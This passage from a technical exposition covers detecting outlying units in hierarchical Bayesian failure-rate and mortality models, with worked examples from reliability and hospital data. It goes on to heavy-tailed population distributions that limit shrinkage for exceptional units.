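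The results do not show why patients at small hospitals died more often. Before matching, those patients were older (84 on average, compared with 78 at the high-volume hospitals) and more of them had dementia (22%, compared with 12%). Matching removed nearly all of the recorded differences, but George and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove unrecorded ones. So the committee's concern about inadequate risk adjustment remains. That concern matters more for judging a hospital's quality than for checking whether the model predicts deaths correctly.

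The revised model can also be unfair to individual hospitals. Most of the 906 hospitals had so few patients that their own records could hardly have produced a high-mortality rating, so the rating depends heavily on results at similar hospitals. George and colleagues note that a good small hospital may be rated poorly because others its size have poor results. They suggest publishing the uncertainty with each estimate and looking for characteristics that identify the better small hospitals.

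If a small hospital is much worse than its peers, the revised model makes it look better than it is. The model pulls the hospital's estimate toward the average for similar hospitals, and with twenty patients on record that pull is still strong. Including patient volume in the model corrects the error for small hospitals as a group, but it can still hide an outlying hospital among them.

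## Testing whether a unit fits the population

Pooling assumes that each unit came from the population. An analyst can check this for a given unit by calculating how likely its record would be if that were true.

### The predictive tail test

Suppose first that the analyst knows α and β. Averaging the Poisson probability of x failures over every λ in the gamma population gives the probability of that count for a unit drawn at random. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

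P(x failures) = [Γ(x+α) / (Γ(α) x!)] × [β/(T+β)]^α × [T/(T+β)]^x

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The test adds the probabilities of the observed count and all higher counts. If the total is very small, either the unit belongs to the population and failed unusually often by chance, or it doesn't belong to the population.

In the running example (α = 2, β = 20), a unit with two years of exposure has no failures with probability 0.826 and one failure with probability 0.150. The probability of two or more is 0.023, so an analyst using a 5% threshold would flag a unit at its second failure.

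The test flags the outlying unit if it has two or more failures in two years, which happens 59% of the time at its true rate of 1 a year. The test misses it the other 41% of the time. In 13.5% of all cases the unit has no failures, so no test for high counts can flag it, and its pooled estimate is a misleadingly low 0.09 a year.

The test can also flag ordinary units by chance. Among 20 such units with two years of exposure each, the chance of at least one flag is 38%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of units, which gives 0.25% for 20 units. The table shows both limits.

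| Exposure (years) | Failures needed, 5% limit | Any false alarm among 20 ordinary units | Outlying unit flagged | Failures needed, 0.25% limit | Outlying unit flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 26% | 3 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 38% | 59% | 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 3 | 42% | 88% | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 99% | 8 | 78% |

When records are short, the correction makes the outlying unit much harder to detect. With two years of data, it cuts the chance of detection from 59% to 14%. With ten years, even the strict test usually detects the unit, while its pooled estimate is still typically around 0.4 a year. A test can therefore reveal a dangerous unit long before its pooled estimate does.

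The same calculation works with published populations. Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used an industry-wide gamma distribution with α = 1.58 and β = 43.96 years for losses of offsite power. Their example plant had one loss in 9.2 years. A plant from that population would have at least one loss in that time with probability 0.26, so one loss is no reason for concern. The plant would need three losses for the corresponding probability to fall below 5%.

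### Two tests on simulated components

*Analysis of Failure Rate Data with Compound Models* (Shultis, Eckhoff and colleagues, 1982) measured how well two tests of this kind detect a single outlier. Its cumulative marginal test has a built-in correction for the number of units. If the suspect has x* failures in exposure T*, the analyst finds each unit's probability of having a raw rate below x*/T* and multiplies these probabilities. One minus the product is the chance that at least one unit would match or exceed the suspect's rate, and the analyst flags the suspect if this chance is 5% or less. In the running example, with 20 units and two years of exposure each, the chance is 38% if the suspect has two failures, 5.5% if it has three and 0.6% if it has four.

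Their binomial test requires equal exposures. To test one suspect among n components, the analyst takes the highest count among the others and finds the probability p that a component would have that many failures or fewer. The chance that at least n − 1 components would do so is

n p^(n−1) (1 − p) + p^n

A small value means that the other components had improbably few failures for the assumed population. Shultis and colleagues also ran this test using one common failure rate instead of the gamma population. Suppose one component out of 20 has five failures and the rest have none. The common rate is then 0.25 failures per component, and the chance that 19 or more components would have none is 4.5%, so the analyst would flag the component with five failures.

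Shultis and colleagues compared the tests by simulating groups of 20 components, each with 10,000 hours of operation. They drew one component's failure rate from a distribution with a higher mean than the others' but the same variance. They then increased that mean and counted how often each test detected the component.

The best test depended on whether the average failure rate was above or below 0.00005 an hour, or half a failure per component. Below that rate, the binomial test with a common rate was the most powerful practical method, provided the exposures were equal. Above it, or with unequal exposures, the cumulative marginal test was better, provided the analyst left out the suspected outlier when estimating α and β. One likely reason the binomial test did better at low rates is that very sparse records contain too little information to estimate two hyperparameters well.

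No test has much power when failures are extremely rare. If components average one failure per million hours, one that fails a hundred times as often would still average only one failure per 10,000 hours. Unusually good components are even harder to detect, because most ordinary components have no failures either.

The results also depended on how α and β were estimated. The best version of the cumulative marginal test matched them to the mean and variance of the raw rates, without subtracting Poisson noise. This exaggerates the spread of the population, which makes the test less likely to flag a unit. The version that subtracted the noise raised too many false alarms when failures were fairly common, and had less power than the common-rate test when they were rare. In a separate simulation, this version gave usable estimates for only 79% of 20-component samples and 39% of five-component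 samples.

For the other methods, the actual false-alarm rate was below the nominal 5%. Shultis and colleagues warned that the power comparison is somewhat unfair because the tests' false-alarm rates differed.

### Why the suspect must stay out of the fit

When Shultis and colleagues fitted the gamma population to all 20 components, including the outlier, neither test detected the outlier in any simulation. The outlier had widened the fitted population so much that its own record looked ordinary.

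The same thing happens in the earlier ten-unit example, where the tenth unit has ten failures in ten years. Under the population fitted to all ten units (α = 0.47, β = 2.45), the probability of ten or more failures is 3.5%. The chance that at least one unit in ten would have a result this extreme is about 30%, so the tenth unit passes. With α and β fitted to the other nine units, the probability of ten or more failures is 0.044%.

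Leaving out the suspect unit also makes false alarms more likely. Among the original nine units, the one with four failures could have had them by chance. The other eight have five failures in 80 years and show no sign of real differences, so the moment equations give them a common rate of 0.0625 a year. At that rate, the probability of four or more failures in ten years is 0.39%. This is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.56% for nine units, so the analyst would flag the unit.

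However, five failures do not determine a rate precisely. Allowing for uncertainty in the common rate, with a standard vague prior, raises the probability to about 1%, so the unit is no longer flagged. This is a good reason to include uncertainty about the population in the test, especially for small groups. It also helps explain Idaho National Laboratory's warning that removing one outlier often exposes another.

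### Several outliers at once

Leaving out one unit at a time can fail when there are two outliers, a problem called masking. Suppose an eleventh unit joins the group and also has ten failures in ten years. When the analyst tests either of the two bad units, the other is still in the fit, and the tail probability is again 3.5%, well above the Bonferroni limit of 0.45%. Leaving out both units at once gives 0.044% for each.

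Testing several units together can cause the opposite problem, swamping, in which one extreme unit leads the analyst to flag an ordinary unit as well. Shultis and colleagues recommended sorting the values, finding the largest gap between neighbours, and testing everything above it as a group. If those units fail the test, the analyst removes them and repeats the search. In the eleven-unit example, the largest gap is between four and ten failures, so the rule picks out the right pair. The rule is less helpful when the bad units' rates increase gradually, because there is no clear gap.

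### Posterior predictive checks

Bayesian checks can account for uncertainty in α and β. The analyst chooses a summary of the data, such as one unit's failure count or the highest raw rate in the group, and simulates many replicate data sets from the model. The p-value is the share of replicates in which the summary is at least as high as in the real data. The checks differ mainly in the distribution from which the replicates are drawn.

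A posterior predictive check simulates a new record for the same unit, using the posterior distribution of its own failure rate:

p(x_rep | x) = ∫ p(x_rep | λ) p(λ | x) dλ

A posterior predictive check uses the unit's failures twice, first to estimate λ and then to judge whether the count is surprising. In the running example, a unit with ten failures in ten years has a pooled estimate of 0.4 failures a year, so the expected count for the next ten years is four. The probability of ten or more is 2.1%. The predictive tail test gives 0.013% for the same record because it calculates the probability for a new unit from the population.

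Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, concluded that this double use of the data can make the check extremely conservative, meaning that it rarely gives small p-values even when the model is plainly wrong. A small posterior predictive p-value is still sound evidence of a poor fit, but a value of 0.4 is only weak evidence of a good one.

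### Comparing a unit with a simulated newcomer

Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, wanted to separate "divergent" units, which do not belong to the population, from units that are merely in its tail. Their mixed predictive check leaves out the unit, simulates α and β from the other units' posterior distribution, then draws a new λ and a new count:

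p(x_rep | other units) = ∫∫∫ p(x_rep | λ) p(λ | α, β) p(α, β | other units) dλ dα dβ

For counts, they include only half the probability of an exact tie:

p-value = P(x_rep > x) + ½ P(x_rep = x)

With α and β fixed at 2 and 20, two failures in two years give a mixed p-value of 0.013, compared with 0.023 for the ordinary tail test.

They also proposed a conflict p-value for models in which it is hard to choose a suitable summary. It compares two independent draws of the unit's rate, one from the population fitted to the other units and one based on the unit's own record with a vague prior. For a Poisson rate, the second draw comes from a gamma distribution with shape x + ½ and rate T. The p-value is the share of pairs in which the population's draw is higher. In the running example it is 0.008.

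Marshall and Spiegelhalter tried these checks on data from a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The data covered operations on children under one year old at 12 English hospitals in 1991–1995. Bristol had 41 deaths in 143 operations (29%), while the other 11 hospitals together had 356 in 3,176 (11%).

| P-value for Bristol | Bristol left out of the fit | All 12 hospitals in the fit |
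|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.0020 | 0.024 |
| Conflict | 0.0019 | 0.024 |
| Posterior predictive | not applicable | 0.23 |

Bristol's p-value, after Bonferroni correction for 12 hospitals, is 0.024 when Bristol is left out of the fit and 0.29 when it is included. At the 5% level, an analyst who included Bristol would miss one of the best-known outliers in British medicine. A posterior predictive check does not reveal a problem.

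The result also depended on record length. When Marshall and Spiegelhalter cut all the counts to about a tenth, leaving Bristol with four deaths in 14 operations, the mixed p-value with Bristol left out rose to 0.056.

Refitting a large model once for every unit is slow, so Marshall and Spiegelhalter recommended first screening the units with the mixed check on the full data, then leaving out any suspicious ones one at a time. They considered the screen only moderately conservative. For K similar units in a normal model, they showed that including the unit in the fit multiplies its squared standardized distance from the population mean by (K − 1)/(K + 1). When K is large, the factor for the posterior predictive check is about 1/(1 + 2ω²/σ²), where ω² is the variance between units and σ² is the sampling variance.

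With 12 hospitals the first factor is 0.85, but Bristol's two p-values imply a factor of about 0.47. The formula assumes that the variance between units is known, whereas in practice it is estimated, and including Bristol raised the estimated standard deviation between hospitals from 0.19 to 0.40. An analyst who uses the full-data check as a screen should therefore follow up any fairly small p-value, without first applying a strict correction for the number of units.

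### Checking the population distribution itself

Bayarri and Castellanos looked at the related question of whether the population distribution as a whole has the right shape. They used the highest group average as the summary and recommended a partial posterior predictive check. This check divides the posterior density by the probability density of the observed summary, which removes the summary's information from the fit. The model's prediction for the summary then depends only on the remaining information in the data.

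They compared this with posterior predictive checks and with an empirical Bayes check, which fits the population to all the data and then simulates new groups from the fitted population. One test used five simulated groups with averages of 0.01, 0.64, 1.56, 1.98 and 6.96, the last of which was drawn from a different distribution. Another used the Bristol data, this time with a beta distribution for the hospitals' death rates.

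| P-value for the highest average | Five simulated groups | Bristol data |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Empirical Bayes, new groups | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Partial posterior predictive | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Bayarri and Castellanos also simulated skewed populations that their model assumed were normal. With ten groups from a lognormal population and a 5% significance level, the partial check rejected the normal model 42% of the time, the empirical Bayes check 6% and the posterior predictive check essentially never. When the normal model was correct, the partial check's p-values were close to uniform, as they should be, even with five groups. The posterior predictive p-values still clustered around the middle of the range with 200 groups.

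These results are strong evidence for using the partial check to test a population's shape. But a rejection does not always mean that one unit is outlying. In the skewed populations, all the units came from the same distribution, so none was outlying.

Their comparison also included a conflict measure by Anthony O'Hagan, which depends on the height at which the population density and the likelihood from the unit's own data cross when both are scaled to a peak of 1. O'Hagan treated values below 1 as no conflict and values of 4 or more as clear conflict. In his example, four groups had averages between 1.3 and 1.7, and a fifth had an average of 4.4. The fifth group scored 4.81 with his chosen priors but 1.36 with vague ones. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's conflict p-value was 0.00 with either set of priors.

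Andrew Gelman, who helped to develop posterior predictive checks, disagreed with the emphasis on rejection. In *Comment* (2007), he argued that all models are wrong and that the purpose of a check is to understand, preferably with graphs, how the data differ from the model. He also pointed out that a posterior predictive check can simulate new groups while keeping the hyperparameters, and that he and colleagues had recommended this for hierarchical models in 1996. In *Rejoinder* (2007), Bayarri and Castellanos replied that they had only set out to choose a suitable distribution for judging the data, which is one part of model checking.

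The two sides largely agree on simulating a new unit from the population, which matters most for outlying units. Gelman's advice is sensible for someone developing a model, but an inspector who must decide which of 200 pumps to open needs a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, so calibration matters. The empirical Bayes result of 0.13 in the table also suggests that simulating a new unit may not be enough if the outlier has already widened the fitted population.

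### Leaving a unit out without refitting

Jackson, White and Carpenter (2012), in *Identifying influential observations in Bayesian models by using Markov chain Monte Carlo*, noted that deleting each observation in turn takes a great deal of computation when every fit requires a long simulation. Importance sampling can avoid most of the refitting. It reuses draws of α and β from the full fit, and gives more weight to those under which the left-out unit's record was improbable. The leave-one-out predictive density is

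p(x_i | other units) = 1 / E[1 / p(x_i | α, β)]

where E is the average over the full posterior and p(x_i | α, β) is the negative binomial probability of the unit's count.

For an outlying unit, a few draws can receive nearly all the weight, which makes the result unreliable. A common version, Pareto smoothed importance sampling, fits a curve to the largest weights and reports its shape as k. A k above about 0.7 is a warning to refit the model without that unit. It also shows that the unit strongly influences the fit, so the unit is worth a closer look, though an influential unit need not be outlying.

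A tail probability is easier to compare between units than the density is. A unit with a long exposure has many plausible failure counts, so each count has a low probability even if the unit is ordinary.

*Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) describes group-by-group conflict checks based on Marshall and Spiegelhalter's approach. The checks use numerical approximations instead of long simulations, which makes fitting faster.

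### False alarms across many units

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. In a large group, an analyst may prefer to limit the expected share of flags that are false, known as the false discovery rate. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst orders the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%/n, and flags that unit and all those before it.

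Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied this to blood-test results from 106 children who had received a hepatitis B vaccine. They modelled each child's antibody level over time as a straight line, with both on logarithmic scales, and the procedure flagged four children's slopes as outlying. Refitting the model without those four children changed the average slope only from −1.07 to −1.12 and revealed no further outliers.

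Controlling the false discovery rate helps little when only one unit is outlying. Unless other units also have low p-values, the smallest p-value must still be below 5%/n, which is again 0.25% for 20 units. The procedure helps more when several units are outlying, provided they do not mask one another.

Leave-one-out p-values are also not independent. Bayarri and Castellanos pointed out that any two of them use almost the same data, and warned that the standard corrections for multiple testing may leave too little power. Bonferroni's correction remains valid under dependence, but the usual guarantee on the false-discovery rate relies on independence or certain kinds of positive dependence.

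### Recent work on conflict between prior and data

For one unit, the fitted population acts as a prior distribution, so research on conflict between priors and data applies here. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) uses a check by Evans and Moshonov, which calculates the prior probability of getting a result no more likely than the one observed. For two failures in two years this again gives 0.023, because the probability falls steadily as the count rises. The paper also reports that when there is a conflict, even the Bayesian inferences most robust to the prior depend on the choice of prior. A flagged unit's pooled estimate therefore deserves particular caution.

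*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) discusses the known problem that models with convenient priors, such as the gamma, can give answers that are insensitive to conflict between the prior and the data. For example, the population weight in the gamma-Poisson model ignores the number of failures. One proposed remedy is to use a range of priors, so that the range of answers widens when the prior and the data disagree.

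*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes checks that can locate a conflict between the group-level prior and an individual unit's data without splitting the data set. This could save computation, but an analyst would still want to know how well these checks detect an outlier that has already affected the fit.

*bayprior* (2026) presents a software package that includes some of these tests, with a default limit of 5%. In its worked example, 18 of 40 patients responded to a treatment, and the p-value of 0.50 gave no evidence against the prior. The default suits a single comparison, but a test with a true 5% false-alarm rate, applied separately to 20 ordinary units, would flag at least one of them 64% of the time.

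### What to do after a flag

A flag justifies an investigation of the unit. Suppose a group contains 20 ordinary units and the outlying one, each with two years of exposure. With the 5% limit, the test flags an average of 0.47 ordinary units and has a 59% chance of flagging the outlying one, so about 44% of flags are false. A mixture model can estimate the probability that a particular unit belongs to a separate component.

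The analyst should first check the recorded exposure, the failure count and the definition of a failure. If those are correct, the analyst should look for a physical or operational cause, such as a different manufacturer or maintenance schedule, which can then be included in the model. If an inspection is cheap and a missed fault could be disastrous, the 5% limit may be better than the Bonferroni limit for deciding when to investigate, despite the extra false alarms.

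Automatically deleting an outlying unit is risky because it can remove evidence of how badly units sometimes perform. If the analyst deleted the four-failure unit from the original group of nine, the predicted rate for a new unit would drop from 0.10 to 0.0625 a year, and the remaining eight would appear to have identical true rates. Deleting the unit would be a serious mistake if it had only been unlucky, or if one new unit in nine will be that bad.

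If the investigation finds no cause, the analyst can fit the model with and without the unit and report both results, as well as the unit's raw rate and its own interval. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the unit and choose a population distribution that allows for occasional extreme rates.

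## Heavy-tailed population distributions

A heavy-tailed population distribution gives extreme rates a small but real probability. This lets the analyst keep an outlying unit in the group without pulling its estimate far from its own record. In the gamma population of the running example, about one unit in 25 million has a true rate of 1 or more failures a year. The proportion is about one in 24,000 in a log-normal population with the same mean and variance, and about one in 120 in the log-Student t population described below.

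### How the tail sets the pull

Write θ for log λ and g(θ) for the population density of θ. For a unit with x failures in exposure T, the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

xθ − T e^θ + log g(θ)

At the peak of the posterior the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

λT = x − p(λ), where p(λ) = −g′(θ)/g(θ)

The left side is the expected number of failures at the estimated rate. The pull, p(λ), is therefore the number of failures that the population in effect subtracts from the unit's count. When λ is below the centre of the population, p is negative and the population in effect adds failures.

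For the gamma population, the pull is p = βλ − α and the peak is at (x + α)/(T + β), the pooled estimate used so far. For a log-normal population with centre μ and scale τ, the pull is p = (log λ − μ)/τ². The table gives the pull for the running example, where μ = −2.505 and τ = 0.637 give the log-normal the same mean and variance as the gamma.

| Rate (per year) | Gamma | Log-normal | Log-Student t, n = 4 |
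|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 18 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 198 | 11.9 | 1.0 |

Under the gamma population, a unit needs far more than 18 failures before its estimate can be close to 1 a year. The log-normal pull, like the gamma pull, grows without limit, but much more slowly. The log-Student pull reaches a maximum and then declines, so the estimate for an extreme enough unit is close to its raw rate.

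Statisticians worked out this behaviour for simpler models in the 1970s. Philip Dawid (1973), in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations*, considered a single measurement equal to an unknown true value plus a random error. If the prior and the error are both normal, the posterior mean is the same fraction of the way from the prior mean to the measurement, however far apart they are. If the prior has a much heavier tail than the error, the prior's influence disappears as the measurement moves away from the prior mean. If the error has the much heavier tail, the measurement loses its influence. Anthony O'Hagan (1979), in *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference*, classified distributions by whether they allow outliers to lose their influence in this way, as the Student t does but the normal does not.

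*Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation* (Meeden and Isaacson, 1977) covers a class of models that includes the Poisson model for counts. Under some conditions on the prior, the posterior is approximately normal around its peak when the observation is very large. The peak is therefore a good summary for a unit with many failures, but it can be a poor one for a unit with only two.

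These results are not guaranteed to hold in a typical pooled analysis. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review cases ranging from one observation and one location parameter to models with many location and scale parameters. They warn that the theory does not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use.

Heavy tails also have a practical justification. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, pointed out that prior information may be substantial about a distribution's location and scale but is very weak about its tails, which matter most when the prior and the data conflict. They called convenient light-tailed priors "dogmatic" because such priors keep pulling the estimate toward them even when the data conflict strongly with them. A gamma population fitted to thirty pumps has the same problem, since thirty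 pumps provide almost no evidence about the one pump in a thousand with an extreme failure rate.

### The log-Student t model

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh proposed a population in which log λ follows a Student t distribution with centre μ, scale τ and n degrees of freedom:

g(θ) = [C(n)/τ] × [1 + (θ − μ)²/(nτ²)]^(−(n+1)/2)

C(n) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. A small n gives heavy tails, and as n grows the distribution approaches the log-normal. The peak of the posterior satisfies

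λT = x − (log λ − μ) w/τ²

with the weight

w = [(n + 1)/n] / [1 + (log λ − μ)²/(nτ²)]

This is the log-normal equation with the pull multiplied by w. At the centre of the population, w is (n + 1)/n, or 1.25 for n = 4, so the model pulls units near the centre slightly harder than a log-normal does. Far from the centre, w falls toward zero faster than the distance grows.

The pull is greatest when log λ is τ√n from the centre, and its maximum is (n + 1)/(2τ√n) failures. In the running example with n = 4, the maximum is 1.96 failures, at a rate of about 0.29 a year. The pull can therefore cancel nearly all the failures of a unit that had two, but it leaves at least eight for a unit that had ten.

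The next table shows estimates for the outlying unit as it fails once a year, with μ, τ and the gamma hyperparameters fixed. Each estimate is the peak of the posterior for log λ.

| Years (and failures) | Gamma | Log-normal | Log-Student t, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
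| 10 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

After two years the three estimates are almost the same. The log-Student estimate rises above half the true rate in the fourth year, whereas the gamma estimate takes 16 years to do so. A heavy tail shortens the period in which the pooled estimate is misleading, but it barely changes the peak until the unit has three or four failures.

The whole posterior changes sooner than its peak does. After two failures in two years the results are:

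| | Gamma | Log-normal | Log-Student t, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Probability of a rate of 1 or more | 6 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

At this stage, the heavy tail does not improve the peak, but it greatly improves the probability assigned to a very high rate. After four failures in four years, that probability is 13% under the log-Student population and still about 3 in a million under the gamma.

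Part of the difference arises because, with the same τ, the log-Student model also has a wider middle of the population. Under this model, 90% of units have rates between 0.02 and 0.32 a year, compared with 0.03 to 0.23 under the log-normal. The variance of log λ is n/(n − 2) times its log-normal value, which is double for n = 4.

The posterior can also have two peaks, one near the centre of the population and one near the raw rate. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh noted this possibility but did not find it in their data. In the running example, a unit that fails twice in its first 0.3 years has peaks near 0.2 and 2.3 failures a year, corresponding respectively to an ordinary unit with bad luck and a unit with a high underlying failure rate. A single estimate is a poor summary of such a posterior. Gaver (1985), in *Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses*, suggested that two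 peaks, or a very small weight, may be a sign that the model needs changing.

### The one-step formula and why it overstates the effect

Solving for the peak takes a few rounds of calculation. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh also gave a formula that needs only one:

log(estimate) = log(x/T) − S × [log(x/T) − μ]

S = (w/τ²) / (x + w/τ²)

The shrinkage factor S is the fraction of the log-scale distance to the centre that the estimate moves. Unlike the gamma model's population weight, S depends on the unit's failure count and distance from the centre.

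For two failures in two years, the formula gives w = 0.26, S = 0.24 and an estimate of 0.55 a year, more than three times the true peak of 0.17. Most of the error comes from calculating w at the raw rate of 1 a year. That rate is far from the centre, so w is small and the formula pulls the estimate only a little, even though two failures are weak evidence that the true rate is near 1. If the analyst recalculates w as the estimate moves towards the centre, w rises and the pull strengthens until the estimate settles at 0.17, where w is about 0.95.

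Fixing w at the raw rate but otherwise solving the equation exactly gives 0.46. The remaining error comes from treating the logarithm of the raw rate as normally distributed with variance 1/x, which is only a rough approximation when there are two failures. With ten failures in ten years, the formula gives 0.86, close to the exact 0.83.

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh fixed the weight because this guarantees a single solution, but it also too easily leaves units with few failures unpooled. Their simulation and some of their results on real records used the fixed weight, so this drawback affects how to interpret them.

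### Protection for the other units

A heavy tail also limits how much an outlying unit can change the fitted population. When the analyst estimates τ by maximum likelihood, each unit contributes a measure of its distance from the centre, which averages 1 for units that belong to the population. In a log-normal fit, this measure is (log λ − μ)²/τ². In the running example, a unit known to have a rate of 1 a year would contribute 15.5, as much as about fifteen ordinary units.

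In the log-Student fit, w multiplies the same quantity and reduces the contribution to 4.0. The contribution cannot exceed n + 1, or 5, however extreme the unit is. The fitted population therefore stays narrower, and ordinary units keep more of the benefit of pooling. A contribution of 4 is still large in a group of ten, though, so the heavy tail reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

### The simulation

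Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh tested the model on simulated groups of 15 units. They drew the logarithms of the true rates from a stretched normal distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal but is not a Student t. They generated Poisson counts, fitted the population, and averaged the squared errors for the smallest, median and largest rates over 200 repetitions. In one experiment the log rates were centred on −1:

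| Mean squared error | Smallest rate | Median rate | Largest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| Log-Student t, n = 4 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| Nearly log-normal, n = 50 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.35 |

Pooling with either the log-normal or the heavy-tailed population cut the error for the median unit by about a third, so the heavy tail did not make estimates for ordinary units worse in this experiment. For the largest rate, pooling with the log-normal raised the error from 0.32 to 0.35, and using the heavy tail instead removed about two-thirds of that increase. The raw rate was still the best estimate for both the largest and smallest rates.

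In a second experiment, centred on −2, the error for the largest rate was again lowest for raw rates (0.27), followed by the log-Student (0.28) and the log-normal (0.30). (For the smallest rate, the 1986 report prints a log-Student error of 0.050, but Gaver's earlier table has 0.0050, which fits the neighbouring figures.) With 45 units and 100 repetitions, Gaver found errors for the largest rate of 2.61, 2.65 and 2.71, in the same order.

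These differences are small, and Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh called the results "suggestive if not dramatic". They argued that the differences were real because every method was applied to the same simulated counts. The simulation was also a mild test, because the largest rate in a group of 15 from this distribution is typically about four times the median, while the outlying unit's rate in the running example is twelve times the median. A harder test would have put one such unit into an otherwise ordinary group and varied the length of its record.

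### Results on real records

The clearest real example of a heavy-tailed population shrinking high rates less comes from a Navy ship. Gaver analysed one year of failures in 254 of its systems. Of these, 178 had no failures, 48 had one, one had nine and another had eleven. Assuming a nearly log-normal population reduced the estimates for the two worst systems to 6.8 and 8.6 failures a year, while assuming a heavy-tailed population reduced them only to 8.2 and 10.2. For systems with one failure, the two estimates were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

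Gaver also analysed losses of feedwater flow, an event that can start an accident, at 30 nuclear generating systems. The fitted median was 2.6 losses a year. The systems whose estimates the model pulled only weakly towards the centre of the group mostly had unusually low rates.

| Losses | Years | Raw rate | Nearly log-normal | Heavy-tailed, n = 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.087 | 0.06 |
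| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 35 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.68 |

The estimates for the two systems with no losses depend heavily on the fixed weight. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Gaver assigned each system a third of a loss when calculating its weight. For the system with two years of exposure, this gives a rate of 0.17, which is very far from the centre, so the weight is small. If the weight is instead allowed to change with the estimate, Gaver's fitted values give about 1.1 losses a year rather than 0.41, almost the same as under the log-normal. The system with four losses in 15 years provides more evidence, so its estimate barely changes, from 0.35 to 0.37.

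In a group of eight categories of leaking globe valves, the imputation had the opposite effect. The imputed rates for the two categories with no failures happened to lie near the centre. The heavy-tailed model raised them to 0.55 and 0.78, compared with 0.41 and 0.56 under a gamma population. Gaver called the two categories' weights surprisingly high and warned that eight is a very small group.

For the 13 aircraft air-conditioners, Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh used n = 5. The log-normal raised the lowest rate the most, followed by the gamma and then the log-Student. The choice of population did not change the middle estimate and changed the highest one only a little. Pooling cut the standard deviation of the middle estimate by about 30% under every model.

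### Does the choice of population matter?

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analysed the aircraft, the feedwater systems and the Farley pumps, and reported no "enormous differences" between the three populations. They saw little evidence that a gamma distribution shrank the largest rates too much, and suggested that using one might be relatively harmless.

The three data sets could hardly have shown large differences between the estimates, because the units with the highest rates had 30, 35 and 22 failures, enough for their own records to dominate under any reasonable population. In the running example, the estimates differ greatly only for a unit that is far from the group and has little data, and none of the three data sets had such a unit at the high end. The true rates were also unknown, so the comparison could show whether the estimates agreed but not which was closest to the truth.

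A gamma distribution can also seem harmless because it widens to fit an outlying unit, as in the earlier ten-unit example. Something similar may explain a later simulation by Gaver, O'Muircheartaigh and Jacobs (1990), in *Regression Analysis of Hierarchical Poisson-like Event Rate Data*. They tentatively concluded that a gamma model can adapt to rates drawn from a log-Student population and may be adequate, particularly if the extra computation for a log-Student model is burdensome. Computation is a much weaker reason to choose the gamma today.

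Shultis and colleagues called the effect of the population's distribution family "almost negligible". They simulated failures from log-normal, Weibull and log-beta populations, all with the same mean and standard deviation. For each family they made 25 groups of 20 components, each component with 50,000 hours of operation, then fitted a gamma distribution. When the true population was log-normal, its 95th percentile was 3.2 failures per 100,000 hours. A gamma fitted by moment matching gave 3.4 on average, closer than the 3.6 from a log-normal fitted the same way. The gamma estimate ranged from 3.4 to 4.7 depending on the fitting method.

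This is good evidence that the fitting method matters more than the distribution family when estimating the 95th percentile. It does not extend to outlying units, because none of the four families had a tail as heavy as a log-Student with small n, and the study compared population percentiles rather than estimates for individual components. In the running example, the gamma and the log-normal have nearly equal 95th percentiles, 0.24 and 0.23 a year, but the probability of a rate of 1 or more is about a thousand times higher under the log-normal. For a unit with ten failures in ten years, the estimated rate is 0.40 a year under the gamma and 0.54 under the log-normal.

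Even within the study, the families sometimes gave different results for low rates. For five components with 2, 3, 10, 11 and 28 failures, moment matching gave a 95th percentile between 2.9 and 3.1 per 100,000 hours with all four families. The 5th percentile was 0.07 or 0.08 for the Weibull and gamma, but about 0.2 for the other two.

### Recent work on exceptional cases

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026), the most recent comparison, uses a classic data set of 18 baseball players' batting averages. Roberto Clemente hit 0.400 in his first 45 at-bats. Standard shrinkage with a normal population predicted 0.290 for the rest of the season, but he hit 0.346.

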